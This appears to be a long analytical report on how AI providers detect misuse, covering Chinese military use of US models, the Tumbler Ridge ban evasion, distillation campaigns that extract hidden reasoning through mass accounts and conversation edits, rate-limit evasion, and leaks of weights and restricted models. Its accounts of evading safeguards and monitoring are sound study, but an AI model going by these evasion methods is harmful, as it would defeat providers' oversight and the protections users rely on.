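Reuters found its case by reviewing more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents, including research compiled by the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, as TechRadar reported. One paper came from Unit 96941 of China's military, which works on intelligence and cyber warfare. According to Aaj TV's *Chinese military used US AI models to train defence systems*, the unit's researchers thought that outside models were unsuitable for classified information. They therefore had GPT-3.5 summarise sensitive military source code and trained a Chinese model on the summaries, which is a form of distillation. The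 Chinese model could then run entirely inside military networks.

The same Reuters report, carried by MyJoyOnline, describes a second case. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close ties to Chinese arms makers, had Claude 3 Haiku write training examples for a system that monitors social media. Their requests probably looked much like those of a company that moderates comments, so the provider would have needed to know who was asking to recognize the misuse.

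Anthropic said it doesn't offer commercial access in China and uses monitoring to detect violations. OpenAI didn't respond to Reuters. It is therefore unclear whether either company noticed these researchers at the time. The companies probably missed them, but they may have banned the accounts without announcing it. The researchers also described their methods in print, and Reuters couldn't have found a unit that did the same work but published nothing.

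Some cases in a provider's own report also started with an outsider. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers nine cases of influence operations, which are secret attempts to sway public opinion. Anthropic found seven of them itself. The other two began with tips, one from OpenAI about fake grassroots posts in Kenya and one from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group.

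All Eyes on Wagner's tip concerned a radio station in the Central African Republic, where a Russian-speaking user had Claude write pro-Russian news. Anthropic rated the reach of eight of the nine operations on a six-point scale. This one scored highest, at four, and the Kenyan one lowest, at one. Two cases are weak evidence, but outsiders who listen to the radio can notice a broadcast that would look like routine journalism in a provider's logs, while Anthropic can sometimes see an operation before it publishes anything.

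### The ban before Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI banned the account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. On 10 February 2026 she killed eight people and then herself. About 25 others were injured, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

CJDC-TV's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* reports that OpenAI found the account itself, using automated tools and human investigation. The company considered telling the police but decided against it. At the time, it referred users only if their activity showed "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to SeekYourSounds, and it judged that this account didn't. It also worried that sending police to people's homes without good reason could distress them.

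The Tumbler Ridge shooter got around her ChatGPT ban with a second account, even though OpenAI had systems to stop banned users from returning. OpenAI discovered the account only after the police had named her, according to CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). The operator of the banned research platform also returned, but he ran a business that depended on access, while she was an 18-year-old with no known commercial motive.

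OpenAI's worry about false alarms is reasonable for automated flags, most of which would be wrong if misuse is rare. It is less persuasive here because people had reviewed this account and staff had discussed whether to call the police. Few accounts get that far, so OpenAI could have set a lower threshold for them without reporting every user who writes fiction involving guns. We can't know whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. The police would have had to decide what to do about someone who, as far as OpenAI could tell, wasn't planning an imminent attack.

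OpenAI was also slow to mention the account after the shooting. It said nothing about the account at a previously arranged meeting with provincial officials the next day. According to the province, OpenAI asked for contact details for the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) the day after that. It then gave the RCMP information about the attacker's use of ChatGPT.

Later that month, OpenAI promised Canada's AI minister that it would get better at recognising banned users who return and give priority to the most dangerous ones. It would also set up a direct contact with Canadian police and strengthen its rules on when to call them, The Canadian Press reported. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, wrote that the company would report the June 2025 account if it found it today, according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*.

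The promised rules still contain the phrase "an imminent and credible risk", which is almost the same as the old threshold. If the June 2025 account would now meet the threshold, OpenAI must be reading those words more broadly or have dropped other conditions. Knowing which would help, because the wording alone gives an employee no reason to decide differently next time.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported. Victims' families filed seven lawsuits in April 2026, and survivors filed 30 more around the start of September, according to The New York Times (2026). They argue that OpenAI should have notified the police when it closed the account. If a court agreed, providers would have a strong reason to report more users, including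 some who mean no harm.

### Why counting bans doesn't help

Providers choose which banned groups to list, so a long list isn't evidence that they catch most misuse. Anthropic states that its cases are the most notable and novel activity it has found and "aren't typical misuse", so it might leave out even large numbers of ordinary scammers.

The total number of influence operations is also unknown. Anthropic itself found seven of the nine it knows about, but its overall detection rate may be lower, because the nine exclude any operation that neither Anthropic nor anyone who contacts it has noticed.

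A rise in bans can also reflect either more misuse or better detection. Suppose a provider bans 1,000 malicious accounts one year and 2,000 the next. If it catches 20% in both years, misuse has doubled from 5,000 accounts to 10,000, and the number it misses has risen from 4,000 to 8,000. If misuse has stayed at 5,000 accounts, the provider now catches 40%, and the number it misses has fallen from 4,000 to 3,000.

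The number of banned accounts may not match the number of offenders. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news. A provider could report that as 29 bans or one, depending on whether it counts accounts or people. A provider that got better at linking accounts to the same person might report fewer offenders even while catching more.

### How to estimate what providers miss

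Testers could measure how much misuse a provider detects by staging harmless misuse themselves. They would open accounts that behave like those of real offenders, for example by running a scam in which other testers play the victims. The provider's investigators wouldn't know which accounts belonged to testers. If they caught 60 of 200 test accounts within a month, their detection rate for that kind of misuse would be 30%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points.

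The result would apply only to the kinds of misuse that the testers copied. It would overestimate how much misuse the provider catches if the testers all made mistakes that have exposed offenders before, such as naming their employers. Some testers would need to use relays, or a customer's key with that customer's permission, because a simple false account doesn't test whether the provider can detect misuse hidden in these ways.

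Existing tests don't directly measure which misuse providers miss. The AI Security Institute and FAR.AI test whether attackers can get past a model's safeguards. But the provider may still ban a successful attacker the next day, and an attacker who asks only harmless questions doesn't need to get past the safeguards. Wu and colleagues posed as ordinary customers, but they were checking relays, not providers. Doing the same to OpenAI without permission would break its rule against unsolicited safety testing.

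**Comparing two lists.** Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch another batch. If a fifth of the second batch is marked, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the fish in the lake.

The same method could work for misuse. Suppose a provider finds 200 malicious operations in a year. Security companies investigate break-ins and find 50 operations that used the same model, without any help from the provider. Ten of those 50 are also on the provider's list, so the provider caught 20% of the ones that outsiders found. If it also caught 20% of all the others, its 200 cases are a fifth of the total:

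total ≈ (provider's cases × outsiders' cases) ÷ cases on both lists = (200 × 50) ÷ 10 = 1,000

The two lists together contain 240 different operations, so about 760 would be on neither list. With only ten matches, random variation alone would put the total anywhere from roughly 600 to 2,000 operations.

The calculation also assumes that being on one list doesn't make an operation more likely to be on the other. That is doubtful, because a large, careless operation is easier for everyone to find. Suppose there are 200 conspicuous operations and 4,000 quiet ones. The provider finds 120 conspicuous and 80 quiet ones, while the outsiders find 40 and 10. Each list is as long as before, but about 24 operations would now appear on both, nearly all of them conspicuous. The formula would give a total of about 417, a tenth of the actual 4,200.

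The estimate can also be too high. If a provider shuts down operations before they leave any trace elsewhere, outsiders can't find them, and the overlap shrinks. Tips can also distort the estimate. Anthropic looked into the Kenyan operation because OpenAI told it about related activity, so counting that operation as two independent discoveries would make detection look better than it is.

Parts of such lists already exist, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and security companies all publish cases, but someone would have to match the cases across lists. This is possible for many of Anthropic's September 2026 cases, because Anthropic published domain names and other identifiers for them. It is much harder for a case like GTG-1002, for which Anthropic published none. A trusted third party could compare confidential lists and publish only the totals.

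**Outside audits.** An auditor could read a random sample of accounts that the provider considers innocent, but because misuse is rare, the sample would have to be large. If the auditor checked 1,000 accounts out of 10 million and found nothing wrong, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%, or 30,000 malicious accounts. A better audit would sample accounts with some suspicious sign, such as a login through a shared proxy, at a higher rate than the rest. The auditor would have little to read for customers with zero data retention.

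The general evaluation that Mariaccia and colleagues found missing in 2025 would have to include accounts the provider took no action against, because an audit of banned accounts alone could show how many bans were mistakes but not how many offenders the provider missed.

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, a public register that lists GTG-1002. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs another. Its entry on the Mexican theft, *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026), has a summary labelled as AI-generated and gives January as the end of the theft, in line with the early reports. Registers like these make known cases easier to find, but they can't show how many cases have not been made public.

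American law also requires providers to report child sexual abuse material. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and California's SB 53 requires reporting of a narrower set of critical incidents. A provider can comply with all these laws and still miss most misuse, because it can report only what it knows about.

If victims such as hospitals, companies and government agencies had to report whether an attacker had used a hosted model, their reports would add information that providers don't have and could serve as the second list in the fish calculation. But many victims wouldn't know, because the attacker's conversations with the model aren't on their computers. Investigators would have to recover the attacker's own records or ask providers to search theirs, and a second list that providers helped compile would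 no longer be independent of the first.

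## Can a model's abilities be copied through its own interface?

The Chinese military researchers in the Reuters report had GPT-3.5 summarise source code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries. They did this without OpenAI's weights, and no longer needed its service after the training. American AI companies now accuse some of China's largest AI developers of doing much the same with well over 100 million answers.

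### How one model learns from another

In distillation, a developer sends questions to a strong model (the teacher), records its answers, and trains another model (the student) to make those answers likely. A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. During training, the student gets a question and the beginning of the teacher's answer. The training software then adjusts the student's weights so that the token the teacher wrote next becomes more probable. The number that training tries to make small is called the loss:

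L(θ) = −(1/N) Σₙ Σₜ log p_θ(yₙ,ₜ | xₙ, yₙ,<ₜ)

N is the number of recorded exchanges, and xₙ is the question in exchange n. In the teacher's answer, yₙ,ₜ is the token at position t and yₙ,<ₜ is all the tokens before it. The student's weights are θ, and p_θ is the probability that a student with those weights gives to a token. The sums run over all exchanges and all tokens in each answer, and log is the natural logarithm. A token in the teacher's answer adds about 2.3 to the loss for that answer if the student gives it a probability of 10%, but only about 0.1 if the probability is 90%.

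A developer that distils its own model can train the student on the teacher's internal calculations or full list of probabilities as well as its text, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. An outside customer usually gets only the text, so the student doesn't become an exact copy. Its quality depends on how many answers its developer collects and how much computing power the developer has for training.

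A student model learns more from answers that include the teacher's reasoning. Suppose a jacket costs $80 after a 20% discount, and the question is what it cost before. A student trained only on the answer "$100" might learn to add $20, which gives the wrong price for most other jackets. If the teacher also writes that $80 is 80% of the old price and divides 80 by 0.8, the student trains on every token of that working and learns a method it can reuse. Companies therefore usually hide a model's full reasoning and show customers a summary.

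OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) describes a test of how much a teacher model's hidden reasoning adds to a student model's training. OpenAI trained copies of one student on the teacher's coding and defensive security work. Some copies saw the teacher's exact reasoning, while others saw only what a customer sees: final answers, summaries of the reasoning, and tool use. After the first round of training, the students that saw the exact reasoning usually did better on cybersecurity tests. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that after further training they stayed ahead only when they could use the most computing power OpenAI tested, and that the other students did better with less. Hiding the reasoning makes distillation less useful, but the visible answers are still good training material.

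A model can also help train another without supplying answers for it to copy. Anthropic says that Zhipu, a Chinese developer known abroad as Z.ai, had Claude grade other models' answers, filter training data and write practice tasks.

### Permission

Developers often use distillation to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. The Frontier Model Forum counts it as authorised when it happens within one company or when the teacher is an open model whose licence allows it. Google Cloud offers distillation as a service. But distilling Gemini without permission breaks Google's terms, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Anthropic reserves the term "illicit distillation" for covert campaigns on an industrial scale.

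Breaking a provider's terms in this way may not be illegal in itself. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property compliance told Caixin Global that American companies had chosen lobbying over lawsuits because neither Chinese nor American law clearly defines distillation (*AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds*, 2026). How a developer gets access may still be criminal. Anthropic says the relays serving these developers open accounts with stolen payment cards and use stolen API keys.

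American companies disagree about how far the government should go. On 24 July 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face. They urged policymakers not to confuse normal ways of developing models with unauthorised data collection, and to deal with such collection through narrow legal and commercial rules. Some signatories have an interest in this. Nvidia sells chips to people who train models, and the next month Meta released an open-weight model that it had openly trained using distillation.

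### What the companies allege

Google reported on 12 February 2026 that it had found more than 100,000 prompts designed to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, apparently to reproduce its abilities in languages other than English. Google says it recognised the attempt as it happened and protected the reasoning. It didn't say who was responsible, but it attributed such attempts in general to private companies and researchers around the world.

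On 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). Caixin Global puts the number of fraudulent accounts at about 24,000. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, which leaves roughly 3 million for the other two. Anthropic says it identified Moonshot partly from data attached to the requests, which matched the public profiles of senior staff, and that MiniMax redirected its campaign within 24 hours of the release of a new Anthropic model.

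According to Lawfare, Anthropic told American lawmakers in June that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. The September 2026 report that also covers Anthropic's espionage and biology cases puts Alibaba's total at more than 151 million exchanges from May to July. It attributes over 23 million to Moonshot in the same three months, over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July, and over 3.4 million to Zhipu in 17 days of June and July.

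Alibaba's two totals overlap, so they can't be added. Even if all 28.8 million earlier exchanges fell in May or later, about 122 million remain for the 56 days after 5 June, or roughly 2.2 million a day. The earlier campaign averaged 640,000 a day. Either the traffic more than tripled after Anthropic complained to lawmakers, or Anthropic later found earlier traffic that it had missed in June.

These totals also don't show how many answers the companies used for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' questions to Claude and presented Claude's answers as coming from its Kimi model. It kept at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek allegedly did the same to some programmers who used its models.

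Anthropic thus received requests from people who didn't know they were using Claude. One, who Anthropic thinks was probably connected with the Chinese military, wanted to know whether a particular man was behaving abnormally in footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Another worked with data from a Russian government agency associated with the defence ministry, and his requests exposed live credentials for a government database. Checking every account holder's identity wouldn't have identified these users, because their requests didn't come through their own accounts.

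A developer can also collect Claude's answers without querying Claude. Qian had heard that relay operators sold their customers' conversations but couldn't find out who bought them. Anthropic now says that SenseTime's training data included conversations bought from such middlemen. It also says that MiniMax set up its own relay through a shell company. The relay offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, so Anthropic infers that MiniMax set it up to collect conversations.

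OpenAI reported a smaller campaign against its models. On 24 and 25 July, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests to try to extract the models' hidden reasoning, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI attributes a core part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot but doesn't know whether one organisation was behind all of it. It also found similar prompts from a wider group of more than 15,000 users, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*.

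The figures come from the companies' own logs, which outsiders can't inspect. But independent researchers showed in early July that they could recover the hidden reasoning from models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They could no longer do so after reporting the weaknesses to the companies.

### How hard each account worked

A provider could limit how much each account can do, but whether that stops these campaigns depends on how many accounts share the requests. The last column of this table gives the average number of requests per account per day.

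| Alleged campaign | Requests | Accounts | Days | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users partly linked to Moonshot, against OpenAI | 16,000 | Over 4,000 | 2 | 2 |
| Moonshot, forwarded customer requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 |
| Xiaomi, March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 | 13 |
| Alibaba, April to June | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 | 45 | 26 |
| Zhipu, ten days in June | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | 280 |
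| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 | 860 |

The busiest accounts may have sent far more than these averages. Zhipu's figure could also be too low, because Anthropic attributes over 3 million exchanges to the company in the same ten days. If all of those exchanges went through the same 273 accounts, each account sent about 1,100 a day on average.

A limit of 500 requests a day per account would leave room for most programmers, although a coding agent can send a separate request for every step it takes. That limit would have caught Alibaba's accounts at their peak, but not Zhipu's at 280. A limit of 200 would have caught both, along with some honest programmers. No practical limit would have caught Moonshot's accounts at six requests a day, because someone asking Claude about a recipe can easily send more than that.

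Alibaba could also have adapted to the higher limit by using more accounts. At 500 requests per account per day, sending 3 million requests a day would take 6,000 accounts, about 2,500 more than it allegedly used. The shop in Cheng's report charged $20 for an identity check, so 2,500 new identities would cost about $50,000 before subscriptions. One of China's largest companies could afford that, though the cost would deter a student.

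A provider therefore has to find what the accounts have in common. Anthropic says Alibaba's software added the same fixed instruction to every request, which could link thousands of accounts that looked unremarkable individually. American security agencies also suggest looking for accounts that never pause, new subscriptions that reach their maximum use immediately, and groups of accounts that act together, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Moonshot's forwarded requests would be harder to link this way, because they came from real customers who asked about different things and presumably didn't send requests around the clock.

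Linking the accounts doesn't necessarily identify the company behind them. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Anthropic found that some of Alibaba's accounts had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, probably because all three used the same relays. And if a company buys its conversations from a reseller, as SenseTime allegedly did, it has no account of its own for the provider to find.

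### The American government's version

The US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published advisory AA26-251A on 8 September 2026 (WaterISAC, *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). In the advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They think the Chinese government probably knew.

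The agencies also claim that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But scale alone can't establish that without a comparison. According to DeepSeek's technical report on V3, which the advisory cites on another point, the model's initial training used 14.8 trillion tokens of text. Ten billion tokens of distilled answers would be less than 0.1% of that. Distillation may still have been important, because a small amount of good data can matter a lot late in training. To support their claim, the agencies would need to show how much worse the models would have been without it.

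Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025 and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until that August. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the claim can't be right as written. The advisory's list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published under a permissive licence, so distilling it would normally count as authorised.

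The agencies also say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's account of Moonshot's campaign doesn't mention Fable and says the vast majority of the forwarded requests went to Opus models. The agencies may have information that Anthropic didn't publish. According to Caixin Global, OpenAI and Anthropic had both pressed for the investigation, so the advisory may not be fully independent confirmation of the companies' claims.

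The advisory's point about DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million is better supported. That figure leaves out the cost of any data DeepSeek got through distillation, so it would understate the full cost of building the model.

### The replies

In April 2026, the Chinese embassy called a White House accusation of industrial-scale distillation "pure slander", according to the headline of PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. China has also threatened "countermeasures" if the United States uses such claims to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). In July, Moonshot denied creating Kimi K3 by distillation. Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's later claims.

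The dates partly support Moonshot's denial. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*, so the burst of requests that OpenAI saw on 24 and 25 July came too late to contribute to it. OpenAI had recorded a small amount of such activity since 1 July, which left little time to train on it before the release. But Anthropic counted Moonshot's exchanges with Claude from May onwards, and some of those could have been useful.

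The published figures also don't show how much of the Chinese models' progress comes from distillation. A developer still needs an already capable student model, computing power and people who know how to train it. Alibaba also used Claude to build training software and study new model designs, which might have helped it as much as the copied answers. The best test would be to train the same model twice, once with the teacher's data and once without. OpenAI's study was somewhat similar, but it compared two kinds of teacher data, on a student that OpenAI chose. Anthropic says its own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected. That is plausible, and the effort these companies allegedly made suggests that they found the answers valuable.

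Critics also accuse the American companies of inconsistency, since they trained their own models on scraped web pages and, in some cases, pirated books. Tom's Hardware cites a report that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to write early training data for its Inkling model. The advisory lists xAI's Grok among the victims, but Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models.

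The charge has force against anyone who claims that training on others' work is always theft. Authors whose books went into Claude without permission may reasonably wonder why Claude's answers deserve more protection. But the charge doesn't show that the allegations are false, or excuse stolen payment cards or sending customers' data to another company without telling them.

### What the defences do, and what they cost

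Anthropic and OpenAI concentrate on protecting their models' reasoning. Claude's customers see only a summary of it, which is less useful for training another model. Classifiers screen for attempts to extract the full reasoning, as other classifiers do for requests about weapons. With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic also began blocking new API accounts from editing the earlier part of a conversation that contains hidden reasoning, because distillers had used such edits to extract it.

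OpenAI and Anthropic both report that attackers can now extract much less of their models' reasoning. In OpenAI's internal tests, automated attackers recovered the reasoning behind an earlier answer 54% of the time from GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time from GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. Anthropic said on 12 October that distillers were getting 90% to 99% less reasoning out of Claude than before, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

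A low average may be less reassuring than it looks. Anthropic describes one developer that tried more than 12,000 ways of extracting Claude's reasoning, found a few that worked, and used those for a larger campaign. If 0.2% of 12,000 methods worked, the developer would have 24, and it needs only one that keeps working until the provider notices. Anthropic's estimate is also limited to the extraction that Anthropic detects.

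These restrictions also cause some problems for ordinary customers. A programmer who can see only a summary of the model's reasoning has a harder time finding out why it made a mistake. If the homework app shortens a pupil's old messages to save money, the limit on edited conversations could interfere. Anthropic lets developers drop the affected reasoning instead, but warns that this can greatly increase the number of tokens the model writes, which customers pay for. It recommends this only as a temporary measure while developers update their software.

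Anthropic says its classifier's false positive rate is below 0.1%. If that rate is per request, an app that sends 100,000 requests a day could have up to 100 wrongly blocked. Some customers would probably be affected more often than others. For example, a maths app that asks Claude to show every step sends requests that look a little like extraction attempts, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that all the common distillation methods have innocent uses. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic also caps usage and charges for blocked requests when it finds persistent abuse, so a customer it misjudged could pay for answers it never received.

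The American agencies' more troubling recommendation is to subtly change the answers sent to suspected distillers. Help Net Security reports that providers could also move suspects to a weaker model without telling them. This would spoil the distillers' training data, and they would take longer to notice it than a ban. But an honest customer who came under suspicion would also get worse answers, and couldn't appeal a decision it didn't know about. Wu and colleagues found signs that relays may be swapping models in much the same way, but until now customers of the official API have had less reason to worry about this.

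Providers also lose revenue by turning away people who, unlike thieves with stolen keys, often pay for what they use. Anthropic acknowledges that it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic.

None of this prevents a developer from training on the final answers. Even a provider that hides the reasoning has to give customers the answers, because those are what it sells.

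### Whether the student learns to refuse

A student model can learn its teacher's refusals if they are in the training data, because training treats "I can't help with that" like any other answer. But someone who wants a good coding model mostly asks coding questions, which the teacher answers, and can delete the few refusals before training. The provider's classifiers, account checks and stored logs aren't part of the answers, so the student can't learn them. The Frontier Model Forum concludes that distilled models learn little, if any, of their teachers' safety training.

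Anthropic says that in its own experiments, a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects. This is probably because general reasoning skill is useful for almost everything. OpenAI similarly warns that a student model trained on many harmless coding answers may learn skills that also help it attack computers.

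The developer of a distilled model can add its own safeguards, so the model doesn't have to be unsafe. Its safety depends largely on whether the developer keeps it on its own machines. Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3, which the Tribune reports an American government centre judged the most capable open-weight model yet for cyber work, able to build a complete exploit. Anthropic says Zhipu had tried to copy such skills from Claude Fable 5 and then turned to less protected American models. It isn't clear how much of GLM-5.3's ability came from these models. Anyone can now download GLM-5.3 and retrain it to remove its refusals, and neither Zhipu nor the American companies can stop them by closing an account.

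## What has leaked from AI developers, and what control was lost?

Zhipu published GLM-5.3 on purpose. Other developers have lost control of material they meant to keep private, through break-ins, careless partners, dishonest employees and their own mistakes. The harm to the owner depends on what leaked. If weights leak, the provider permanently loses control over that copy. Source code, the human-readable text of a program, helps competitors imitate the program and attackers look for weaknesses in it, but it doesn't contain the model. People who get into a restricted hosted model can use it only until the provider shuts them out. Internal data, such as passwords or file names, may help someone break in later.

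| Leak | Date | What got out | Could the owner undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI | October 2022 | Weights and source code | No |
| Google's data-centre designs | 2022–2023 | Trade secrets | No |
| Meta's LLaMA | March 2023 | Weights | No |
| Mistral's Miqu | January 2024 | Weights, in compressed form | No |
| Claude Code | March 2026 | Source code of a program that uses Claude | No, but Anthropic could change the program |
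| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Use of a restricted model | Yes, by ending the access |
| Anthropic's business systems | October 2026 | Staff messages, salary data, customer contacts | Only the access, not any copies |

### Three models whose weights got out

NovelAI sells subscriptions to a service that writes stories and draws anime-style pictures. In October 2022, days after it launched its image generator, an intruder got into its code repositories and took the source code and the model's weights, which only its staff were supposed to have. Copies spread through file-sharing networks, and people ran the model at home and blended its weights into new models. NovelAI could secure its repositories, but it had no way to recall the copies, so it lost exclusive use of a model it was charging for. It had built the model by training Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, on anime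 pictures, so the leak gave the public a better way to draw anime but no fundamentally new ability.

Meta announced its language model LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers whose applications it approved. On 3 March someone posted a link to a copy on the message board 4chan. People downloaded it through BitTorrent, which lets downloaders share pieces of a file with one another, so Meta had no central server to shut down. Meta asked sites such as GitHub to remove copies and download tools, but within days of the leak programmers had the smallest version running on laptops.

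Meta hadn't trained LLaMA to refuse requests, so people who obtained the leaked model had no safeguards to remove. Meta lost control over who used the model, but it soon gave up much of that control voluntarily. In July 2023, it published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use, including most businesses.

In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it was an older Mistral model and that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. The copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help an owner trace where a file came from. This may make a customer more careful, but it can't undo a leak. Mensch suggested that the uploader might consider giving Mistral credit, and didn't publicly demand that Hugging Face take the model down.

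The American research organisation RAND (2024) cites LLaMA and the Mistral model as leaks that nobody could reverse, and ranks one of them, arguably both, among the strongest models of their day. Even LLaMA was surpassed 11 days after the link appeared on 4chan, when OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-4. Leaked weights stay in circulation but lose value as better models come out, so few people who can download GLM-5.3 would choose the original LLaMA.

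Meta and Mistral had both given the file to outsiders. Vetting each recipient offers limited protection, because one person is enough to leak it. If each person with a copy independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 3% with 30 people and 63% with 1,000.

### Half a million lines of code

At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, about 500,000 lines. Companies usually compress programs like this before release, which makes the code hard for people to read, but this release included a map file, which developers use to trace compressed code back to the original. Futurism reports that a post on X about the leak drew tens of millions of views. Anthropic said the cause was "human error, not a security breach".

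Digital Applied, a marketing company's blog, says copies of the leaked code appeared across GitHub within hours. It says the code contained switches for 44 unreleased features, references to unannounced models, and Claude Code's security checks. It warns that attackers can now design software projects that trick the agent into running harmful commands. That is plausible, but determined attackers could already study the compressed version, so the leak probably saved them time more than it gave them a new kind of attack.

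The leaked code did not include Claude's weights. A competitor who copied the program would still need a model to run it with, and would need an account to use Claude. Anthropic therefore kept all its control over the model itself. It could also rewrite the exposed checks in the next version, although people who had read the code would still know how the old ones worked.

### A restricted model, reached through a contractor

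In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of companies, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, because it feared what hackers might do with the model. Later that month other people turned out to be using it too. According to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, Anthropic was looking into a report of unauthorised access through the systems of an outside firm that helps it develop models. It had found no sign that its own systems were compromised.

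Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* relays Bloomberg's account. A contractor's employee used their existing access to Anthropic's services to reach Mythos, then let others in. The group guessed the model's online address from the naming pattern of Anthropic's earlier models, which it had learned from a data breach at Mercor. Mercor recruits people to give feedback on AI models, so it holds information from several developers.

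Mercor's attackers got in through LiteLLM, an open-source tool that another group had compromised. They allegedly took about four terabytes of data. Meta paused its contracts with Mercor afterwards.

Tom's Hardware probably overstates the role of the stolen data when it concludes that the breach at Mercor caused the one at Anthropic. An address alone doesn't normally let anyone in, and the contractor's employee already had access to Anthropic's services. But the data saved the group from having to search for the address, and Anthropic couldn't protect the data because it was on Mercor's computers.

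The group reportedly asked Mythos only for simple things, such as websites, so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. A classifier that looks for cyberattacks would not have flagged those requests. Anthropic needed to recognise that the people sending them were unauthorised, which is difficult when the requests arrive through a contractor with authorised access. The day after Bloomberg's report, Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating, so the timing doesn't show whether it had noticed the group before the report.

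Anthropic could end this access by withdrawing the contractor's permissions, but that would not undo what the users had already done with the model. If a user had found flaws in a bank's software with it, he would still know about them after losing access.

### How outside testers got into Anthropic

Early in October 2026, a start-up called Cathedral told Anthropic that it had entered the company's internal systems. Cathedral, which sells cyber operations to the US government, was taking part in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find security flaws. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's researchers tried for several days without success, then gave the job to AI agents, which gained access within 12 hours through flaws in other companies' business software. Inc. Russia, summarising The Washington Post, says the researchers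 tried Anthropic's own software before turning to outside products.

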